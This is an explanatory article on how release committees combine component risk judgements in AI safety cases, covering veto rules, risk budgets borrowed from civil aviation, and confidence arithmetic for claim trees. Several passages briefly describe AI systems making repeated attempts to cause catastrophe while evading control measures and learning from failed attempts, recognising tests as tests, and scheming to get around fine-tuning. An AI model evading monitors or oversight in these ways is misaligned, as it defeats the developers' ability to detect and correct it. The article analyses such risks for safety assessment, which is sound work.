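# Combining component risk judgements in AI safety cases: veto rules, weighted scores and holistic judgement

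## What is a safety case, and which components does it judge?

A safety case is an organised set of reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to do the same. A developer writing one has to divide the question of whether the system is safe enough to release into smaller judgements, such as how likely the system is to help someone make a biological weapon, how well a filter stops dangerous answers, and whether a test measures what the testers think it measures. Somebody must then combine those judgements into a decision to deploy the system, deploy it with restrictions or hold it back.

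Decision-makers can combine component judgements in two main ways. Under a veto rule, they release the system only if every component meets its own limit, so a single failure blocks release. The other way lets a strength in one component offset a weakness in another. Assessors can do this with a stated formula that adds up component scores (a weighted rule), or they can weigh all the evidence together and reach an overall verdict without a formula (holistic judgement). Two committees with the same evidence can reach opposite decisions because they combine it differently or because they disagree about what counts as a component.

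### From evidence to a release decision

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) trace safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators were moving from checking compliance with detailed rules to setting goals and leaving operators to show how they met them. The offshore oil industry and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s. Habli and colleagues also report critics' complaint that robust evidence for the method's effectiveness is missing, and concede that industries adopt it largely because it looks sensible.

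Definitions of a safety case differ little. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, repeats a British defence standard's requirement that the case be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and show that the system is safe when people use it for a particular purpose and in particular surroundings. Most writers on AI soften "safe" to "acceptably safe" or "safe enough", because no useful system is free of risk.

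A safety case has a top claim, subclaims that support it, and evidence at the bottom. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about some object, and evidence as an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. Safety engineers usually draw the whole case as a tree. One common format is goal structuring notation (GSN), a kind of flow chart that shows claims, evidence and context and how they relate (Safety Critical Systems Club, *What is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)?*). An engineer can draw the tree down from the top claim or up from the available evidence (ASEMS, *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*).

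*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches such a tree for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, defined as a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The supporting argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. This argument is divided into several capability red lines, which are levels of dangerous skill that the model must not reach. The bottom of the tree contains test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), a record of the expert consultation that set the red lines, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the model's skills.

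A reviewer reads the tree from the bottom up. If the tests are sound and measure the relevant skill, the reviewer can accept that the model stays below that red line. If the reviewer accepts this for every red line, and accepts that a model below all of them poses no unacceptable risk, the top claim stands. If one subclaim fails, the top claim loses support, though it may still be true. Buhl and colleagues place the burden of proof on the developer, treating a system as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. In the process they describe, the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the result goes to decision-makers, such as a board of directors or a regulator.

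In addition to the tree, a board needs a way to combine judgements of the components into a yes-or-no decision. For example, reviewers may accept nine subclaims and doubt a tenth, or they may judge the risk to be low in three categories of harm and high in a fourth.

### Six steps for building a case

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed procedure for showing that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period, the deployment window, is below a limit such as 0.1%.

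The first step is to define the whole deployed system, which they call the macrosystem, including all the models, other software and people involved. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the scope of the deployment. The developer also states the exact decision it proposes, such as giving 1,000 test users access through a chat window. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that drawing the system's boundary too narrowly leaves out some risks that are the developer's responsibility, while drawing it too widely makes the developer answer for risks it can't control. Lee and colleagues add that when a company builds on somebody else's model, the supplier may update the model without notice, so that the system in use is no longer the one the reviewers examined.

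In the second step, the developer specifies unacceptable outcomes. "The system won't cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test, so the developer replaces it with concrete statements, for example that the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) will not leave the company's servers. In the third step, the developer justifies assumptions about the setting that do not depend on how the AI behaves, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights without help from an AI system. Independent auditors could check this assumption by attacking the company's security.

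In the fourth step, the developer divides the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to study, such as one AI agent and the classifier that monitors its outputs. In the fifth, the developer assesses the risk that each subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome on its own. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer can use here: that the system is unable to do the harm in any realistic setting (inability), that it is unable to do it under the restrictions in place (control), that it is able to do it but reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference).

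For the fifth step, a naive model gives each of *n* subsystems the same independent probability *p* of causing the outcome, which makes the overall risk 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 subsystems at 0.001% each, that is about 1%. Clymer and colleagues reject this model, partly because developers would react to a failed attempt. They consider a developer that withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one clear attempt. The risk is then the probability that there is at least one competent attempt, multiplied by the probability that, if there is, an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If attempts are independent, the second factor equals P(success) / [P(caught) + P(success)]. For example, if an attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the developer catches it 19% of the time, the second factor is 1/20, or 5%. They warn that real attempts would not be independent, since a system that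 fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls. To correct for this, they suggest letting the system make some failed practice attempts before testers measure its success rate.

The sixth step is to assess the macrosystem as a whole, including outcomes that subsystems could bring about only by acting together.

Some safety engineers think this procedure starts too late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety cases in other industries run from the start of development until the system is retired, whereas Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the deployment decision. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. The objection matters for a release committee because choices about training data and model design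 affect many of the risks that the committee will later see as separate items.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Those guidelines did not cover deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

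### Harm categories, system parts and claims

"Component" can mean three different things in this setting, and a rule that every component must pass has a different effect with each.

A harm category is a kind of damage with its own risk estimate, such as biological misuse or cyber misuse. A system part is something engineers can build, test and replace, such as the model, an output filter, a monitor, the tools the model can use, or another agent that works with it. Habli and colleagues also count human operators as parts, so they want assessors to judge the wider system and its setting as well as the model. A claim is a statement in the argument, such as "the test questions cover the skills that an attacker would need".

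A single fault can look different in each of these lists. Suppose a tester finds a way around an output filter that helps prevent both biological and cyber misuse. In the list of system parts, one item has failed. In the claim tree, every claim that relies on the filter is now in doubt. In the list of harm categories, nothing has failed if other safeguards still keep both risks below their limits. A committee that promises to hold back any system with a failed component therefore has to say which list it means.

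The difference between judging system parts and judging harm categories matters most for safeguards, the measures that prevent or limit harm. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that others can help if one fails, and it evaluates whether they are sufficient in combination. A veto on each system part would fit this design badly, because no single layer has to be enough. A veto on each harm category fits better, because the committee can assess each category's residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards.

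The three lists also use different units, so assessors cannot simply add the figures together. They measure a harm category by the probability of the harm, a filter by the share of dangerous requests it misses, and a claim by how sure they are that it is true. A filter that misses 5% of dangerous requests does not create a 5% risk of disaster, because most of those requests would not lead to one.

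### Risk and confidence

The risk of an outcome is the probability that it happens. Confidence is an assessor's probability that a claim is true, including a claim about risk, and doubt is one minus confidence. Buhl and colleagues separate risk from confidence in their sketch. The safety objective sets the risk limit of one in ten million per year, and the developer separately reports its confidence in each claim.

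Suppose an assessor estimates the yearly risk of some harm at 0.5% and is 90% confident that the reasoning behind this figure is sound. The remaining 10% is the chance that the risk differs from the estimate, not the chance of the harm itself. If the assessor thinks the risk would then be 4%, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%. Nearly half of that total comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong. A report that gives only the 0.5% leaves this out, and one that gives only the 0.85% doesn't show how much of the figure better evidence could remove.

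Confidence in a risk estimate can also change while the system stays the same. If testers discover that a model recognised their test as a test, its behaviour in use is no more dangerous than before, but they have less reason to trust their estimate of how dangerous it is. Such doubts are significant for AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead.

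### "Conjunctive" and "holistic"

"Conjunctive" has two meanings in this literature. It can describe a logical "and" in an argument, where the top claim follows only if every subclaim is true. Clymer and colleagues use the word this way for links in their claim tree, and optionally attach probabilities to the claims. In the study of decisions, it describes a rule under which an option must pass every test, which is the veto rule.

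The logic of a safety argument can differ from the rule a committee uses to judge it. For example, the top claim "the combined risk across all harm categories is below 2%" may rest on one estimate per category. The argument needs every estimate to hold, so its logic is an "and". But a committee that applies only this combined limit is not using a veto rule, because a low risk in one category can offset a high risk in another. Conversely, a committee may require every category to stay below its own limit even though the argument within a category offers alternatives. Clymer and colleagues give an example of an "or" argument, in which a system is likely safe if either it cannot replicate autonomously, or its weights are secure and its actions are monitored well enough.

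The word "holistic" is also ambiguous. Clymer and colleagues use "holistic safety case" to mean a complete one that runs through all six steps, and it may be highly formal, with a number on every claim. They also warn that guidelines for assessing safety cases "holistically" may lack objectivity, using the word in a sense close to the everyday one of overall judgement. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, uses the everyday sense too. He opposes requiring a company to halt development when auditors find its safety case unconvincing, partly because he expects the verdicts to rest on unprincipled judgement. But he also wants governments to make holistic judgements about how fast AI should advance. A committee can have a complete safety case without making a holistic judgement, and vice versa.

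### Two invented systems

We can compare the rules by applying them to the same invented figures for two invented systems, A and B. Each figure is the residual risk in one harm category, meaning the probability that the system, with its safeguards in place, contributes to severe harm of that kind within one year of release.

| Harm category | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 0.2% | 1.2% |
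| Cyber misuse | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Unsanctioned action by an AI agent | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Theft of model weights | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The release committee limits risk to 1% in each category and 2% across the four categories combined. Both limits are far looser than the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration, and their only advantage is that they keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

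## What does an all-or-nothing rule guarantee, and what does it miss?

The committee's limit of 1% in each category is a veto rule. To state the rule in general, let *r*ᵢ be the residual risk in category *i*, and *t*ᵢ the limit for that category. With *n* categories, the committee releases the system only if

*r*ᵢ ≤ *t*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n*.

The committee can also divide each risk by its limit and require that the largest result not exceed 1. System A's largest result is 0.9, for cyber misuse, so it passes. System B's is 1.2, for biological misuse, so it fails even though its risks in the other three categories are very low.

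Some assessors use ratings such as low, medium, high and critical instead of percentages. Suppose they give the whole system the rating of its worst category, and the committee releases a system if that overall rating is medium or lower. This is the same veto rule, because the worst rating is medium or lower exactly when every rating is. Each category's limit is the boundary between medium and high. Such ratings form an ordinal scale, which ranks risks without measuring the distance between them. A system with four medium ratings gets the same overall rating as one with one medium and three lows, although its total risk may be several times as high.

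The limits need not be equal. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower limits for graver harms, and point to a grid that the International Civil Aviation Organization uses, with five levels of probability and five of severity. The graver the harm, the lower the probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable. For AI, they suggest that the lowest level of severity might be 10 to 100 deaths and the highest the total disempowerment of humanity.

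### Why a committee might want fixed limits

Under a veto rule, a developer can't make up for a 3% risk of biological misuse by cutting the risk of cyber misuse to almost nothing. The rule seems right when the harms fall on different people, or when nobody could undo them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe deciding what risk is tolerable as a social and political matter that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. An assessor who offsets one risk against another has taken a position on that matter, perhaps without noticing.

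The rule is also easy to audit. An auditor compares each estimate with its limit and has no weights to dispute, and the developer can see from a failed comparison which risk to reduce. Written limits make it harder to persuade a committee to approve a release that fails one, because someone who wants the release has to challenge the estimate or ask the committee to change the limit, and both leave a record. But the pressure may shift to the assessors. If the limit is 1%, they will know that an estimate of 1.05% blocks the release and one of 0.95% does not, even though nobody can measure the risk that precisely.

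Clymer and colleagues make a related case for turning guidelines into hard standards, which a system either meets or fails. They argue that hard standards are more objective than guidelines and improve accountability and transparency. One of their examples is a rule that a navigation system must estimate an aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles, at a specified reliability. Another is Anthropic's 2023 commitment to take specific measures to secure a model's weights if the model could survive and replicate on the internet.

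They want an explicit safety argument behind each standard. For Anthropic's commitment, that is their "or" argument about replication, secure weights and monitoring. An inspector can check the security measures without revisiting the argument. But if the argument has a gap, for example because a model could do serious damage without replicating, a company can meet the standard and still release a dangerous model.

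They recommend hard standards "where appropriate", not a pure veto rule, and note that regulators usually combine such standards with qualitative evaluation. A single hard standard settles one question, and a committee creates a veto rule only when it requires a system to meet all the standards.

### Small risks add up

A system can pass every limit and still carry a large total risk. If a system has ten independent risks of 1% each, the probability that at least one harm occurs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With fifty such risks, it is nearly 40%.

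A system that meets every limit has a total risk of at most *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ, because the probability that at least one harm occurs can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the risks are independent. (If the harms tend to occur together, it can be well below the sum.) But perhaps nobody chose this figure, and it rises each time the committee adds a category with its own limit. In the running example, four limits of 1% allow a total of up to 4%, twice the committee's ceiling. The sum also leaves out any harm that isn't on the list.

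### Where one category ends and the next begins

A veto rule's verdict also depends on how the committee draws the categories. Suppose the committee splits "biological misuse" into help for non-experts with known biological threats and help for experts with new ones, each with a limit of 1%. This is a natural division, and Google DeepMind used it in an early version of its safety framework. If System B's 1.2% consists of 0.7% for known threats and 0.5% for new ones, B now passes. The system is as dangerous as before, but the committee has raised the total biological risk it permits from 1% to 2%.

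Merging categories has the opposite effect. If the committee merges cyber misuse and the theft of model weights into "cybersecurity", System A's risk in that category is up to 1.3%, so it fails. The committee can thus reverse both of its verdicts by redrawing the categories. This can happen without bad motives. Specialists tend to make finer distinctions as they learn more about a field, so the best-studied harms could end up with the most categories and the largest combined allowance.

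AI companies draw their lists of risks differently. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares early frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's categories included persuasion, which Google DeepMind's did not, while Google DeepMind had a category for models that speed up AI research. McDermid and his co-authors, who are safety engineers, object that such categories are not hazards or failure modes in the engineering sense. They regard faster AI research as a possible common cause of the other risks on Google DeepMind's list. A committee that assesses faster research as a separate category may count the same harm twice, or miss it if the people assessing each category assume that someone else has covered it.

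The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had a similar problem. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), its regulations set different assessment criteria for different aircraft systems. As manufacturers began to integrate previously separate systems, some were unsure which standard applied. The agency responded with more consistent criteria for all systems, partly to make it less likely that gaps between the rules would leave a hazard unaddressed.

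### Safe systems that fail noisy tests

So far we have assumed that the committee knows each risk exactly. In practice it relies on tests, and a test sometimes fails a safe system by chance. Suppose a system must pass ten tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe system. If the errors are independent, a safe system fails at least one test with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the errors have a shared source, the same safe systems tend to fail several tests, so fewer safe systems are rejected.

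To bring the overall rate of false rejections back to 5%, the testers would have to cut the rate for each test to about 0.5%. They can do that by gathering more data, which takes time and money, or by making each test easier to pass, which lets more dangerous systems through.

An easier remedy is to repeat any failed test once and accept a pass on the second attempt. The chance that a safe system fails the same test twice is 0.05², or 0.25%, so across ten tests the rate of false rejections drops to about 2.5%. But if each test also has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system, a second attempt raises that chance to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, and a third raises it to 27%. A committee that uses a veto rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts before testing starts, or a developer can keep retesting a dangerous system until it passes.

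### Dividing up a total: the case of civil aviation

Engineers deal with accumulating risk by choosing the total limit first and deriving the separate limits from it. If the total limit is *T*, the committee picks separate limits that add up to no more than *T*. Any system that meets them all then has a total risk of at most *T*, whether or not the risks are independent. Splitting a category no longer increases the permitted risk, because the committee has to split that category's allowance too.

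Bloomfield and Rushby call such an allowance a "risk budget". They note that the routine work of running a worldwide AI service, such as distributing software updates, also uses some of this budget and leaves less for the AI itself.

The best-known example comes from civil aviation. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to showing that aircraft systems meet safety regulations, describes how British regulators arrived at their figures while certifying Concorde. They put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million (10⁻⁶) per flight hour, and estimated that roughly 10% of such accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. For a new aircraft, the probability of a severe accident from such hazards should therefore be below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

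Checking a design against that total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning failures that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among the 100 gave each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. An engineer could then check one failure condition without waiting for everybody else's figures.

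The guarantee depends on the assumption that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions. An aircraft with 300, each exactly at its limit, could have a total risk of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The FAA still uses 10⁻⁹ but no longer relies on this derivation. It states that the figures are not targets for accident rates, and that it keeps them because aircraft designed under its combination of numerical and qualitative guidance have had an acceptable safety record. The limits are looser for less severe failures, at about 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" ones and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones.

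The agency also does not treat a calculated probability as enough. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. This is a veto over system parts, and it suits a design with layers of protection, because any one part may fail as long as its failure alone is not disastrous. A committee reviewing an AI system could apply the same test without probabilities, by working out whether severe harm would follow if, say, the output filter stopped working.

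The guidance includes a worked example about failures that nobody notices when they happen. In one case, a catastrophe requires both a visible failure, with a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a flight of two and a half hours, and a hidden failure of a backup, which may have been broken for up to 1,000 hours, with a probability of 4 × 10⁻³. The combined probability is 10⁻⁹ per flight, which is within the limit. But the design still fails because the FAA also caps the probability of the hidden failure at one in a thousand, so a manufacturer can't use one very reliable part to make up for a backup that is too likely to be broken already.

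Within a single failure condition, however, engineers add up the probabilities of all the fault combinations that could cause it and compare the sum with 10⁻⁹. A manufacturer therefore can't raise the total allowed probability by presenting each combination as a separate condition with its own limit. Aviation thus limits the total probability within each failure condition and applies a veto rule across conditions.

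For the rarest categories of failure, the FAA may also accept a calculated probability up to three times the nominal limit, and sometimes more. This makes sense when the calculations are too uncertain to distinguish 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ from 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, and it reduces the number of designs that narrowly fail.

### How much of this AI can borrow

Dividing up a total requires a credible list of the ways in which things can go wrong, and a believable number for each.

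A limit on each listed hazard doesn't protect against a hazard that the engineers have missed or misjudged. Listing the hazards is difficult even in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft was caused by a failure to build its systems to their safety requirements. Investigators have traced the accidents to requirements that didn't deal with all the hazards. In the 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the manufacturer had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in one sensor.

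Hazards are harder to list for AI because a general-purpose model has no fixed setting and its developer doesn't know most of the ways it will be used. Nuclear engineers deal with an unlimited range of events by defining worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, but Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be difficult to define an adequate set for AI. They also complain that the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul don't explain how the hazards they cover were chosen.

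In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to make the search for hazards more systematic. Assessors work through a taxonomy of a system's aspects, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and available actions, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. This should reveal hazards that a list of familiar worries would miss, though the researchers concede that no current method can completely guarantee safety.

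Numbers are also hard to obtain. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system may fail in ways its designers didn't anticipate. Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2024 that the usual tests, such as red-teaming, give very low confidence, and that the field lacks a theory of how much confidence a test result deserves. Cotra's 2026 remark about the lack of settled methods suggests that the problem remains, at least for loss of control.

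Wisakanto and colleagues propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and combining the results in a report card. Broad bands reflect uncertainty better than precise figures do, but they make it hard to apply a limit on total risk. All four of System A's risks lie between 0.1% and 1%. An assessor who knew only this could say that A meets every category limit, but could only place its total risk between 0.1% and 4%, or between 0.4% and 4% if the harms never occur together. The committee's ceiling of 2% falls inside both ranges, so the assessor could not tell whether A meets it.

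The committee could still enforce its ceiling by allowing at most one category in the band from 0.1% to 1% and requiring the other three to stay below 0.1%. The total would then be at most 1.3%, whereas with two categories in the higher band it could reach 2.2%. But because the estimates are so coarse, the committee would turn away many systems whose true total is below 2%.

Aviation also has a way to handle risks that nobody can quantify. The FAA exempts some emergency cabin equipment from its probability limits because evacuations vary too much to determine the probabilities. Instead, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. The FAA also considers it infeasible at present to quantify flight crew errors. Many AI harms depend on the behaviour of users and attackers, which is probably no easier to predict. A committee could likewise require specific safeguards,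 which would keep the rule all-or-nothing without relying on a doubtful percentage.

### The two systems under each limit

In the running example, the committee has a figure for every category, so it can apply both of its limits. System A's four risks add up to 2.1%, and System B's to 1.5%. Treating the risks as independent gives almost the same totals. The table also includes the category limits obtained by dividing the 2% total limit equally among the four categories.

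| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% in each category | Passes | Fails on biological misuse (1.2%) |
| At most 2% in total | Fails (2.1%) | Passes (1.5%) |
| At most 0.5% in each category | Fails on cyber misuse (0.9%) and unsanctioned action (0.6%) | Fails on biological misuse (1.2%) |

A committee that applied only the category limits would release A, which has the higher total risk. One that applied only the total limit would release B. This committee applies both limits, so it releases neither.

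Limits of 0.5% would make a separate check on the total unnecessary, but they would also block B, whose total is well within the ceiling. The committee could divide the 2% unequally and give biological misuse 1.2% or more to let B pass. But if it did so after seeing B's results, it would lose the protection against pressure that fixed limits provide. If it set the shares beforehand according to severity, biological misuse would probably get one of the smallest shares.

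Adding the four probabilities also treats every severe harm as equally bad. If a biological attack would kill far more people than the other harms on the list, B may be more dangerous despite its lower total, and the separate limit on biological misuse gives the committee a reason to hold B back.

Before returning to the committee, A's developer needs to cut the total by 0.1 percentage points, and can do so in any category. B's developer has to cut the risk of biological misuse by 0.2 points, and no improvement elsewhere will help.

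## How does doubt add up when every claim must hold?

System B's total risk of 1.5% is below the committee's ceiling, but that conclusion depends on four estimates, any of which could be wrong. Most safety cases have far more than four such claims. If all of them must hold, a little doubt about each can add up to a lot of doubt about the conclusion. Reviewers can refuse to accept the conclusion until every claim withstands every known objection. They can also give each claim a probability and calculate how much confidence in the conclusion remains.

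### The logical standard in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a method for building and reviewing safety cases, starts with the logic of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) treat the argument as an approximation to a deductive proof. Evidence must support the lowest-level claims strongly enough for reviewers to accept them as true. At each step above, the subclaims together must guarantee the parent claim.

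Most steps also have a side-claim, which states a condition the step depends on. Suppose an engineer argues that a system is safe because every hazard on a list is under control. The side-claim is that the list is complete. A side-claim is logically another subclaim, but many of the remaining doubts about an argument concern such conditions, so it helps to write them down separately.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to think that a claim may be false or unsupported. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined developer that promises to take its AI system offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack. The promise relies on a claim that monitoring will detect any such attack within one day. A reviewer objects that earlier attacks went unnoticed for many weeks. Until the developer answers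 this objection, the monitoring claim is unsupported. Even if the evidence elsewhere in the case is strong, every claim that relies on the monitoring claim is then unsupported too, including the seven-day claim and the top claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

This is a veto rule on claims, whereas the previous section's rule applied to risks. The claims also stay unsupported if reviewers investigate the objection but can't settle it. A claim counts as false, rather than just unsupported, only if reviewers confirm a defeater that asserts the claim's exact opposite.

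Even when every claim must hold, somebody has to add up small doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, want a case to be "indefeasible", which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. They accept that nobody can remove every doubt. For example, engineers may have good reason to design a system to tolerate two faults, but it could still meet three. A developer can leave such a residual doubt in the case after showing that its risk is negligible. The number of these doubts also matters. Ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable where a hundred would not be.

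One simple way to track doubt is to count how many defeaters the developer has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that the developer has resolved nine out of ten. A committee can't tell from this ratio how much confidence it justifies, and a developer can improve it by adding trivial defeaters and resolving them.

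### The product and the sum of doubts

A purely logical verdict also hides differences between cases. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a developer lowers the threshold for acceptable evidence and collects less of it, the case can still pass, although everyone should be less confident in the case. They therefore add probabilities, but only after a case has passed the logical review.

Suppose assessors are 95% confident in each of System B's four estimates, meaning they think the true risk is 95% likely to be no higher than the figure in the table. How confident should they be that all four estimates hold?

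If the claims are independent, learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. The probability that all *n* claims are true is then the product of the separate confidences:

*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ.

For System B, that is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%.

Assessors often don't know whether claims are independent, but they can still work out a minimum. Take two claims with doubts *d*₁ and *d*₂. The probability that at least one is false equals *d*₁ + *d*₂ minus the probability that both are false, because the sum counts that case twice. So the probability that at least one is false can't exceed *d*₁ + *d*₂. Adding further claims one at a time gives the same result for any number of them: the probability that at least one is false is no greater than the sum of all the doubts. Since each doubt is one minus the confidence, the probability that all *n* claims are true is at least

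max(0, *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ − (*n* − 1)).

The "max" is there because a probability can't be negative. For System B, four doubts of 5% add up to 20%, so the assessors can be at least 80% confident that all four estimates hold.

This minimum doesn't require the claims to be independent. Barrett and colleagues write that it does, but they have confused independent claims with claims that can't be false together. The minimum is exact when no two claims can be false together, while for independent claims the right answer is the product of their probabilities, which is slightly higher.

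The probability that every claim is true can't exceed the probability of the least probable claim. If System B's four estimates all come from one method, and are therefore either all right or all wrong, the answer is 95%. When claims tend to be true or false together, the correct figure is above both the sum-of-doubts minimum and the product, although Bloomfield and Rushby thought in 2022 that any good estimate would lie between those two.

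They also gave a reason for multiplying the confidences even when the claims are not independent. The probability that A and B are both true always equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. They argued that in a case that has passed the logical review, assessors judge each claim while already taking the others to be true. If so, the confidence assessors report for B is their confidence in B given A, and the product is exact. It is uncertain whether assessors think this way, so a committee would do well to ask them.

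Either calculation gives the probability that the whole argument holds, but the conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. If System B's risk of biological misuse were 1.4% instead of 1.2%, one of the four claims would be false, but the total risk, 1.7%, would still be below the ceiling.

The claim trees that Clymer and colleagues use contain "or" links as well as "and" links. For two independent claims with confidences *a* and *b*, the formulas are

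- "and": *a* × *b*
- "or": 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*).

In the "or" argument about replication, suppose assessors are 80% confident that the system cannot replicate, 90% confident that its weights are secure and 90% confident in the monitoring. Security and monitoring must both hold, which gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The argument succeeds if either that pair holds or the system cannot replicate, which gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.19, or about 96%. Each "and" tends to lower confidence and each "or" tends to raise it, so a developer with two separate arguments for the same conclusion is in a much better position than one whose single argument needs two claims to hold.

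### A seven-part argument about cyberattacks

Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to the seven-day promise, which they developed from a published template for arguing that a model can't do serious harm through cyberattacks. For each of the three claims that support the promise, they chose one confidence level based on the evidence and another for a side-claim about that evidence, such as that a test of the shutdown procedure resembled real conditions.

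| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of cyberattack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The seventh element is a side-claim, held with 80% confidence, that the three activities follow one another without delay. Multiplying the confidence in all seven elements gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 17%. The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the guaranteed minimum is 0.

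The researchers made up the inputs for illustration, so the 17% is not a finding about any real system. More informatively, they asked how confident an assessor would have to be in each of the seven elements to reach 95% overall, if all were equally certain. Each would need about 99.3%. The product method gives 99.27%, the seventh root of 0.95, and the sum of doubts gives 99.29%, by dividing the permitted 5% of doubt by seven. In an argument with 100 elements, each would need about 99.95%.

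Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such figures for claims about the future. One of the claims here depends on whether executives would switch off a profitable product. Barrett and colleagues add that even 95% may be too low for the most serious harms.

They also tried to make such estimates easier to reproduce, using a variation on the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Instead of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies estimated the probability that each of eight objections to the cyber safety case was valid. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the objections, and 19% for the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning.

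Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, but agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that the answers are right. In a separate test on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those from the forecasting website Metaculus, which is some evidence in the panel's favour. But 100 questions are too few to test a claim of 99.3% confidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster with that confidence on every question would expect less than one error.

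Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the calculation is more useful for comparing what to work on next than as an absolute score. Besides the objection about undetected attacks, they considered the objection that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. Under the logical standard, either objection would have stopped the case before any calculation, so they set both aside for the exercise. They supposed that refuting the detection objection would raise confidence in the detection claim, given the evidence, from 60% to 85%, and that refuting the other would raise confidence in the claim about managers from 80% to 90%. The first change raises the overall figure from 17% to 25%, and the second raises it only to 20%. If the two take similar effort, the developer should investigate detection first.

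Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 safety practitioners. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably turn qualitative information into a single figure.

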